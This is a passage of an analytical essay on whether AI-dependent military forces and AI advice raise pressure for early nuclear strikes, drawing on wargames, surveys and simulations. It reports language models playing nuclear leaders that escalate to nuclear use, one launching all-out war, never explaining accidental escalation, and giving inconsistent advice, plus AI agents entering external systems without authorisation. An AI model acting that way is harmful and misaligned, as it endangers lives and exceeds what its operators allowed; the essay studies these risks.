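No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, almost 90% of the teams with an exploit went on nuclear alert, and teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

The evidence is stronger for some of these differences than for others. If each condition in the second scenario had about 27 teams, then nine teams used nuclear weapons, six with only an exploit and three with both an exploit and a vulnerability. Half of all the teams had an exploit. If having one made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from that half is about one in 700. The difference between six and three could easily be due to chance. So could the difference in alert rates in the first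 scenario, since a difference that large between groups of about 29 teams would occur by chance about one time in six.

None of the 27 vulnerable teams used nuclear weapons, but that is also too few teams to rule out a serious risk. If each had a 10% chance of using them, there would still be about a 6% chance that none would. A 10% risk would be far too high to accept in a real crisis.

#### Why vulnerability made teams cautious

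Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Several said this was because they doubted their weapons would still work. No written plan linked a decision to use nuclear weapons to fear about the team's own vulnerability.

The players seem to have assumed that the flaw would spoil their own attack too, which in Ellsberg's terms raises the threshold for striking first. In the earlier example of a fragile force, striking first was worth −60 and being struck first −150, for a threshold of 0.4. If the owner suspects that an enemy has already compromised its weapons, striking first might be worth only −120, and the threshold rises to 120/150, or 0.8. But the neighbour hadn't used its exploit yet, so a team could still have fired while its weapons worked. Use-or-lose pressure should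 be strongest in that situation, yet hardly any players treated it as a reason to strike early.

Vulnerable teams did take other dangerous steps. Some gave lower commanders authority to launch or proposed automatic retaliation, and some planned to announce this to deter the neighbour from using its exploit. In the first scenario, one team that had both an exploit and a vulnerability told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system.

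#### Why the exploit made teams bolder

The exploit encouraged teams to target the neighbour's nuclear forces. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote explicitly about a counterforce campaign. Twenty planned to use the cyber exploit alone, 19 planned to combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without it. Many players considered the exploit less escalatory than bombing because it was covert and the neighbour might not work out who was responsible.

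Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence, and I think the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest in one respect.

The organizers told players in the instructions that the exploit would probably work, so a team's reliance on it is weak evidence of overconfidence. Stronger evidence is that just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans for the second scenario anyway. Schneider adds in a later essay, *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, that players with little nuclear expertise were more inclined to use the exploit and to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal.

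The exploit could also expire, so its holders faced use-or-lose pressure too. The game can't distinguish that pressure from confidence in a good weapon, because every exploit came with the same warning about access. A version in which some teams knew their access would last for years could distinguish them.

#### What the players could not experience

Teams submitted one plan per scenario and never faced a live opponent, which made the games easy to compare but did not show how two plans would interact. One team might order a "covert" attack on nuclear command that another team had told its commanders to answer with nuclear weapons. Two governments could end up in a nuclear war this way even if neither fired first out of fear.

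Schneider and colleagues also deliberately chose an unusually powerful exploit. They note that a real one would be unlikely to work so well unless the victim had a highly centralized command system with little backup. This makes the vulnerable teams' calm more impressive, since a milder threat should have frightened them less. But the teams holding the exploit may have acted more boldly than a government would with a less reliable tool.

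Group discussion may have restrained people too. One player said his teammates overruled him and "impeached" him as leader for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Advisers can argue with a real American president, but the president alone has the authority to order a launch.

Because nobody dies if a plan fails in a wargame, players may take risks that a real leader would refuse. If so, their reluctance to use nuclear weapons is even more striking. But players also don't feel the fear of someone who believes missiles may land within the hour, and that fear is central to the theory of use-or-lose pressure. Wargames are more useful for studying how people reason about a choice than for estimating how often they would make it.

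### Drones, autonomous weapons and a losing war

AI-dependent forces will probably include many vehicles without crews, and people may react differently to losing them than to losing crewed ones. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this with 28 people who had military experience. He divided them into seven teams and gave each 30 minutes to plan a response to a simulated attack in which a hostile state shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost a drone, and the other three lost a similar aircraft and its crew of four.

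None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, and all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a one in 35 chance that the three strike recommendations came from exactly those three teams. The teams that lost drones joked about it and called the aircraft disposable, but they still proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force to discourage further attacks.

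Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Russia's responses to Turkey in 2015 fit this pattern. Russia publicly ignored the incident when Turkey destroyed a Russian drone in October, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

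These results concern retaliation for a small loss that has already happened. A state that relied on a few drones to watch for an attack might react very differently if it started losing them. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke escalation, and that this could happen sooner if the state has a small fleet.

Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflict more frequent but each incident less likely to escalate. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a 4% chance of escalating. If drones raised the number of incidents to 30 and cut the chance to 2%, the expected number of escalations would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 a year.

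Autonomous weapons raise a different problem because they can act before anyone decides to escalate. In a RAND wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, much as some teams in the hacking game announced automatic retaliation. RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single game can show that such an outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

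Losing a war may put more pressure on leaders to strike early than any exposed system does. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) reports on 15 wargames about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the Chinese teams faced a defeat that might threaten the Communist Party's rule. In Ellsberg's formula, the prospect of such a defeat lowers the value of waiting, even if leaders don't fear an American first strike. AI could add to this pressure by making a conventional defeat faster or more complete.

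### Restraint after cyberattacks

States have rarely answered real cyberattacks with force, despite many chances to do so. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) reviews studies of wargames, surveys, cyber operations during conventional wars, and large sets of cyber incidents. None of this research links cyber operations to more violent crises, and some of it suggests that cyber operations can calm a crisis.

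Scholars explain this in several ways. The physical damage is usually small or temporary, as with Stuxnet. People seem to react less emotionally to a hacked network than to a bombing. Civilian and military networks also depend on each other, so an attacker may fear harming itself or provoking a similar attack.

Military responses to hacking have come mostly in conflicts that were already violent. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, during a weekend when the two sides were exchanging rockets and air strikes. States also use exploits they have prepared once they have decided on war. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers whom Western governments linked to Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that served the Ukrainian military. Other European countries also lost service, but none responded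 with force.

This record is strong evidence about ordinary cyber operations but much weaker evidence about a crisis between major powers. In addition to the reasons Healey and Jervis give, attackers usually choose operations they don't expect to start a war, so the record contains few of the operations most likely to start one. Nobody has openly tested how a nuclear state would react to finding that a rival had cut its command system during a mobilization.

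The hacking game suggests that restraint weakens as a crisis gets worse. In the first scenario, teams that were vulnerable themselves used their exploit about half as often as teams that weren't, and fear of a similar reply seems to have deterred some of them. In the second scenario, 92% of the vulnerable teams with an exploit used it. Some said they had to assume the neighbour had already compromised their own system. Here fear did push people to act early, but with a cyberattack rather than a nuclear weapon.

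Schneider argues that a state is most tempted to attack deliberately when its rival's nuclear network runs through a few large hubs, because the attacker can then be confident of the effect. The attacker is less sure when the network has many small parts and several routes between them. Modern warning systems combine both designs. They have many more sensors than before, so losing one does little harm, but the data increasingly go to a few processing centres that use machine learning. An exploit against one of those centres could resemble the exploit in the game more closely than one against a single satellite would.

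Some governments say they would act early. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law threatens nuclear use if its leaders judge that a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is coming. A small state has good reason to make such a threat whether or not it would follow through, so the law is better evidence of how North Korea wants to appear than of what it would do.

### Conventional forces that depend on AI

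The argument about fragile AI was first made about conventional forces, but none of the games directly tests it for them. In the second hacking scenario, 85% of teams ordered air attacks, but the neighbour had already invaded, so these were not first strikes. Reluctance to use nuclear weapons may be a poor guide to whether a cabinet would bomb jamming stations or a cyber unit's headquarters while it still could, because leaders have far fewer inhibitions about conventional attacks. In 1967, exposed conventional forces helped to start a war.

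The players' instructions also told them plainly that the vulnerability existed and what it would do, which the owner of an AI-dependent force would probably not know. A real cabinet might hear that someone had copied its targeting model, that two analysts disagreed about why, and that retraining would take ten days. Such doubt could make leaders cautious, as it did in the game, or persuade them that they had to act before the situation became clearer.

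The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for many more experiments on how AI influences people making hard decisions. A useful experiment would begin before any shooting starts, with two live teams of equal strength playing against each other. Both would depend on AI for targeting, and each would receive an ambiguous report of an intrusion. They should also be able to switch to a slower manual system, since most governments would probably prefer that to either attacking or losing everything.

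## Whether machine speed and advice leave leaders less time and choice

Switching to a manual system, or waiting for an ambiguous report to become clearer, takes time that a leader may not have. AI can free up some of that time by sorting sensor data and preparing options faster, but this helps leaders only if they use the time to think.

The recent American record suggests that armed forces may use the time AI saves to do more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how an Army corps using the Maven system needed 20 people to do the work of a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes. At roughly the war's opening rate of 1,000 targets a day, ten reviewers on duty around the clock could give each target about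 14 minutes of one person's attention. If software raised the number to 10,000 a day, they would have less than a minute and a half for each.

A government that detects incoming missiles has to judge the warning before they land, so unlike an attacker, it can't choose to slow down.

### Alarms and identifications before machine learning

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the error.

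Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so it is hard to say how close the world came to war. But the case does show the value of a few minutes, which Petrov used to compare the alarm with other evidence. Better software might have recognized the reflection and spared him the decision, but software that merged satellite and radar data into a single high-confidence assessment might have hidden the disagreement between them that made him suspicious.

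Twenty years later, American crews in Iraq trusted their equipment when they shouldn't have. In March 2003 a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the two accidents to a mixture of machine and human failures, made easier by a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings.

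Engineers wrote the rules that both systems followed. Neither system used modern machine learning, so the cases can't show how often a trained model would make such mistakes. They are better evidence of how people work with automation under time pressure.

A general habit of distrusting machines would not have been safe either. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

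### What an alarm means during a crisis

How far a leader should trust an alarm depends on the quality of the sensor and on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks when there is no attack. In quiet times, the leader thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack at any given check.

In a million such checks there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms would be real, or about 9%.

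If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 100, a million checks would include 10,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 9,900 of them and give 990 false alarms. An alarm would now mean about a 91% probability of attack, although the sensor is the same. For a government with a first-strike threshold of 0.6, an alarm that was previously a reason to investigate now appears to be a reason to attack.

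Deception can make that figure badly wrong. If an enemy secretly raises the false-alarm rate to 10%, the sensor gives 99,000 false alarms and 9,900 correct alarms.

| Situation | Real alarms per million checks | False alarms per million checks | True chance that an alarm is real | What the leader believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| Crisis | 9,900 | 990 | 91% | 91% |
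| Crisis with secret deception | 9,900 | 99,000 | 9% | 91% |

An enemy would seldom want its opponent to believe in an attack that isn't happening, but it might want to discredit the warning system before a real attack. Unusual activity during a crisis could also raise the false-alarm rate, even without enemy interference.

Operators would eventually notice if the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 10%. With one check a day, false alarms would go from about one every three years to about one every ten days. The danger is greatest if the rate rises during the crisis, because the first false alarm may arrive before operators have seen enough of them to notice the change.

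The leader may also start with the wrong estimate of the chance of attack. If that chance was really 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the undamaged sensor would raise it to about 50%, not 91%. AI could cause this error too, for example if a model that summarizes intelligence exaggerates the enemy's preparations. The leader would then overestimate the chance of attack both before and after the alarm.

#### Why a second sensor is worth waiting for

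Suppose a second sensor of the same quality watches for the attack by a different method, as the Soviet radars did. The crisis figure of 91% falls to about 9% if the second sensor gives no alarm, and rises above 99.9% if it does. Waiting a few minutes for the second report can therefore help more than greatly improving the first sensor.

Checking one sensor against another only works if they make mistakes independently. If the same model processes data from both, a flaw in that model could produce two false alarms that seem to confirm each other. AI that speeds up the first assessment is most useful when it leaves time for a separate check rather than replacing it.

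### Whether people follow a machine's wrong advice

The warning example assumes that the leader takes the sensor's stated reliability at face value. Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries to test how readily people defer to a machine. The samples represented all adults in seven of the countries and urban adults in China and Russia.

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. They were told that the suggestion came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing.

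People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the strongest backgrounds. This pattern fits Horowitz's expectation that overconfidence comes when a technology is new. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the survey is weak evidence of how experts would behave.

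Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

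Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, failing to accept correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, with almost no difference between them. Some of those people may have been confident in their first answer rather than particularly distrustful of AI.

This is fairly good news about officers, but the reason for the difference is unclear. Military training may have helped, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, although adjusting for this did not remove the difference. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey.

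The cadets were also more likely to change their answers when their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when testing was still under way (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference. Trusting well-tested advisers more is sensible, but it offers no protection against secret deception, because a system keeps its good test record even after an enemy has learned to fool it.

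A nuclear warning system can also correctly report no attack for years, a condition the experiment didn't reproduce. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. After years of correct reports, operators could stop checking the system. The experiment also couldn't measure cases in which people fail to act because a machine gives no alert.

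A warning usually has to pass several people before it reaches a president, which should stop some false alarms. If each of three officers had an 18% chance of accepting a false alarm and they judged independently, all three would accept it only 0.6% of the time. But the officers may look at the same display, and the third knows that two others have already accepted the alarm, so their judgments may not be independent. Procedures can also remove their discretion by requiring them to trust the machine.

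### Language models in charge of nuclear states

Leaders may soon get advice from language models about what to do, as well as warnings about what is happening. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examined how such models behave when they make the decisions themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

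On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A return to pre-crisis positions scored 0, nuclear signalling 125, and a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

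Press accounts disagree about what a widely reported 95% figure means. Payne's paper uses it for two different findings. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and 95% of games included an action scored at 450 or above, which he calls tactical nuclear use. That label is too narrow, because the range also includes threats against cities, scored at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires a weapon, so the share of games with actual nuclear use could be lower than 95%. In at least one game, where GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, which scores well below 450, in 40 turns.

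All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. No model made a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model chose was returning to pre-crisis positions.

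#### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action score without a deadline | Average action score with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
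| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

The win columns leave out games in which a model played itself. Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with a deadline. It reached a score of 450 or more in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its reasoning on the last turn of a contest over minerals was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude and Gemini were each about as aggressive with a deadline as without one.

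A deadline resembles use-or-lose pressure because a side that is behind will lose whatever it fails to save in time. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. Games without a deadline concerned alliances and shifting power, while those with one included a threat to the regime's survival and an expected nuclear attack. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

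The rules also made late escalation attractive. Territory shifted towards whichever side took the more escalatory action, and nobody could retaliate after the final turn. A real leader who uses a nuclear weapon at the last moment still has to deal with the consequences. Because the more restrained side lost territory under these rules, GPT-5.2's losses in the longer games are poor evidence that restraint fails in real crises.

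One scenario nearly instructed the models to strike first, but they did not all respond in the same way. Its prompt stated that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required nuclear action before the enemy was ready. In one game with this prompt, Gemini launched all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. In another, Claude questioned the intelligence, opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and eventually won.

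### When the question or the settings change

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, reports less alarming results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend what to do in 151 short scenarios written by specialists. Half the scenarios concerned escalation, and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They produced 9,514 questions by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to the scenarios, and put each question to each model five times.

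In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. They chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

These figures conflict with Payne's less than they first appear to, because the benchmark counts single answers and he counted whole games. In an average game, the two sides made about 31 choices in total. If each choice had an independent 5% chance of scoring 450 or more, about 80% of games would include at least one such action. The benchmark also has no opponent, score or last turn.

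Its most worrying result for anyone seeking advice is that models often answered the same question differently. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could ask again and might get it. But a consistent model isn't necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

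The models' answers also varied by country. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some countries' real policies are to threaten nuclear use earlier than others. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike had less effect, raising the rate by between 4 and 8 percentage points for three of the eight models. GPT-5.2's rate rose by 4.2 points, a much smaller change than it showed under Payne's deadlines.

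If small changes in wording can alter a model's advice, they can also make it more cautious. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried to do this with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. The model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 types of action. Elbaum and Panter ran the game ten times for each change they tested and scored how far the countries escalated.

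Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48%. Prompting the model to reason privately about ways to calm the situation before it acted reduced the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That seems too strong for an experiment with one small model and a few dozen runs. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less, and the scoring didn't consider whether they achieved their aims. An adviser who can make a model less aggressive by adding fewer than 50 words can probably make it more aggressive just as easily. Lowering the temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer more often, which is an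 improvement only if that answer is good.

### From a model's choice to a leader's decision

None of these simulations included a human leader who could take or refuse the advice. If a model wrongly recommended a nuclear threat in 15% of crises, leaders who followed such advice half the time would make a reckless threat on its advice in 7.5% of crises, and leaders who followed it 2% of the time would do so in 0.3%. The simulations provide some evidence about how often models give such advice, but none about how often leaders would follow it. The aircraft experiments measured how often people follow wrong advice, but a cadet with seven seconds to identify a plane is in a very different position from a president with advisers.

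A model playing a leader also lacks some of a real leader's reasons for restraint, such as having family in a targeted city and having to live with the consequences. Payne suggests that the models may treat tactical nuclear weapons casually partly because they feel no fear and partly because they were trained on Cold War writing that treated such weapons as usable. Human wargames have a similar weakness, but their players are the kind of people who would make the decision. Jensen and colleagues gathered no human answers to their scenarios, so the benchmark can't show whether the models are more or less aggressive than officials would be. An earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, though that game had no nuclear options.

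Advice could still narrow a leader's choices without persuading anyone to follow a particular recommendation. If staff use a model to draft the options, a president might choose freely from a list that leaves out the best one. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample of questions, the models did so in 19% of escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. Time pressure would make an incomplete list more harmful, because a president with ten minutes is unlikely to ask for a new one.

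Elbaum and Panter point out that speed can be a weakness in a crisis, because leaders often need to slow things down and let tempers cool. A model that produces a full military plan in seconds makes acting quickly feel possible, even when nothing requires it.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents entered external computer systems without authorisation. If one entered a military supplier's network during a crisis, investigators might mistake it for a rival government's hacker, which could lead to the misreading that Hoffman describes.

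The rival government might know nothing about the intrusion and deny it honestly, but it would also deny it if it were responsible. In Payne's simulations, models that escalated by accident never told the other side that the escalation was unintended, and opponents treated it as deliberate. Human governments may be more willing to explain themselves. But the company that built the agents might need days to work out what they had done, and a government that thought an attack was close might not wait that long.

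## Measures that could reduce the pressure to act early

A government that can keep fighting without a compromised system has less reason to act before it knows who was behind the intrusion. It can prepare for this on its own, while other measures require a rival's cooperation. Both kinds of measure reduce the pressure to strike early only if they change what a state loses by being struck first, what an attacker gains by striking first, or how likely each side thinks an attack is.

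### Fallbacks that leaders trust and rivals can see

In the earlier example, the owner of the AI-dependent force valued peace at 0, striking first at −60 and being struck first at −150, so it would attack if it put the chance of an enemy attack above 0.4. If crews can switch to human operators and older equipment, and this improves the outcome of being struck first to −110, the threshold rises to 60/110, or about 0.55.

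A fallback reduces the pressure to strike early only if leaders trust it. If they think it has an even chance of working, they value being struck first at −130 and the threshold is about 0.46, however good the fallback really is. A general will struggle to persuade them that it works in the middle of a crisis. They need to have seen it work beforehand, preferably in an exercise where someone turned the AI off without warning.

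A fallback reduces the rival's temptation to strike first only if the rival knows about it. Suppose the rival values striking first at −60 and being struck first at −100, which gives a threshold of 0.6. If it learned that its target could fight on, striking first might be worth only −85, and the threshold would rise to 0.85. If the fallback is secret, the threshold stays at 0.6. Announcing a fallback doesn't help much, because a state without one has the same reason to claim it does. Large exercises with the network off are better evidence, since the rival can watch them by satellite and listen to the radio traffic, but they also show the rival how much slower the force is without AI.

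A fallback makes a force better at attacking too. If it also improved the owner's value for striking first from −60 to −50, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to only about 0.45 instead of 0.55, removing much of the benefit.

The main drawback is the number of people required. The Army corps that used Maven to do the work of 2,000 people with 20 can't return to the old method with only those 20. Keeping even 200 people in practice would take ten times the staff the software needs, and they would spend most of their time preparing for something that may never happen. Armed forces sometimes decide that such preparation is worthwhile. In 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars, which it had largely dropped years earlier, partly because officers worried about attacks on satellite navigation. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd,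 2026) mentions a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026 to protect human skills as the military adopts AI. Congress has not passed the bill.

### Independent models, separate networks and survivable forces

A state can also make it harder to deceive all its systems at once by using several models and sensors. This mostly improves its estimate of whether an attack is coming. Suppose three independent detectors each miss 5% of attacks and give a false alarm in 1% of checks.

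| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one detector | about 0.01% | about 3% |
| At least two | about 0.7% | about 0.03% |
| All three | about 14% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two out of three models to agree seems a good compromise if the models fail independently, but that is hard to achieve. In a 1980s experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Military models would probably share even more failures, because good pictures of an enemy's missile launchers are scarce and every team would want to train on the same ones. Three teams also cost roughly three times as much as one, and officers need a rule for what to do when the models disagree.

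Shanahan recommends that American leaders require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. A president who knew that two alarming reports came from the same model could treat them as one piece of evidence. These disclosures would become less useful as AI spread, since almost every report would include one.

Separating nuclear from conventional networks reduces entanglement, so the loss of a battlefield satellite would raise less fear of a nuclear attack. The United States is partly doing this, with new satellites for nuclear communications and different ones for battlefield use. It has to pay for two sets of satellites and ground stations where one might have been enough. The separation may also make conventional satellites more tempting targets, because an enemy could attack them with less fear of provoking a nuclear response. That seems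 worth accepting if the alternative is a nuclear war by misunderstanding, but it could make the early days of a conventional war worse.

Survivable nuclear forces reduce vulnerability the most, since they make being struck first less disastrous and give an attacker less to gain. They are also the most expensive measure. The 12 missile submarines the United States is building will cost well over $100 billion, more than most nuclear states could afford. Shelters, decoys and practice at moving launchers cost far less. A state that instead buys more missiles able to destroy an opponent's silos may feel safer while giving the opponent a new reason to strike first.

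These measures make an expiring exploit less valuable, though they don't stop it from expiring. An attacker who disables one model out of three, or a system with a working fallback, gains less by rushing to use the exploit.

### Promises to keep a person in control

In the best-known agreement between rivals, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is narrower than some accounts suggest. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but it still allows AI to sort warnings and draft options. The statement binds neither country. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step.

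Other texts also have gaps. Shanahan points out that an early draft of the American-led Political Declaration on military AI included a call for governments to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Because of the word "informing", this could cover warning systems as well as launch orders. The final version, which about 60 countries have endorsed, doesn't mention nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States promised the same human involvement in a 2022 working paper for a UN treaty conference, but that paper doesn't mention AI.

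In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, led by Mexico, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution isn't binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Its adoption shows that many states without nuclear weapons want a say over these systems, but they don't operate them.

In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi reportedly agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, not only those about nuclear weapons. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave a weaker version, that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. A commander who approved a list of 1,000 machine-chosen targets at once would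 satisfy the second version and perhaps the first. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

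Even a precise and honest pledge to keep humans in control would leave most of the pressure to strike early in place. It would help prevent a machine from launching by itself, and it would rule out the automated threats that Schwartz and Horowitz tested. But it would not stop a president from acting on a false alarm from a deceived sensor, a general from using an exploit this week because it may not work next week, or a leader from firing because an enemy has found his launchers, since a human is in full control in each case. In Ellsberg's terms, the pledge would slightly lower the expectation of an attack that nobody ordered, while barely changing the harm of being struck first or the value of striking first.

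The insecure states that Horowitz expects to find automation most tempting may also be the least willing to make such a pledge.

### Leaving nuclear command alone

A mutual promise not to attack nuclear command and control would reduce the pressure to strike early if both sides believed it. Each would have less to fear from being struck first, and neither could plan on disabling the other's retaliation. In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed that the United States seek such an understanding with Russia and China, covering cyber intrusions as well as attacks.

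Two existing agreements offer partial precedents for protecting command and warning systems. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. Their agreement covers reactors and similar sites. A list of command bunkers and network links would be far more sensitive, and useful to an attacker.

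States would have to decide whether a promise not to attack nuclear command systems covers satellites and radars that also serve conventional forces. If it does, an army could protect its most useful satellites by adding nuclear communications equipment to each. If it doesn't, the promise may fail in a conventional war, the kind of war in which it's needed. Today a government that finds a hacker in its nuclear network can suppose that he was spying, since such spying is common. If both sides had agreed to ban these intrusions, the same discovery would look much more threatening, even if a third country had sent him.

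### An incidents agreement and the US–China channel

Horowitz also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It set rules for manoeuvring at close range, banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, and had the two navies meet regularly to discuss complaints. Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

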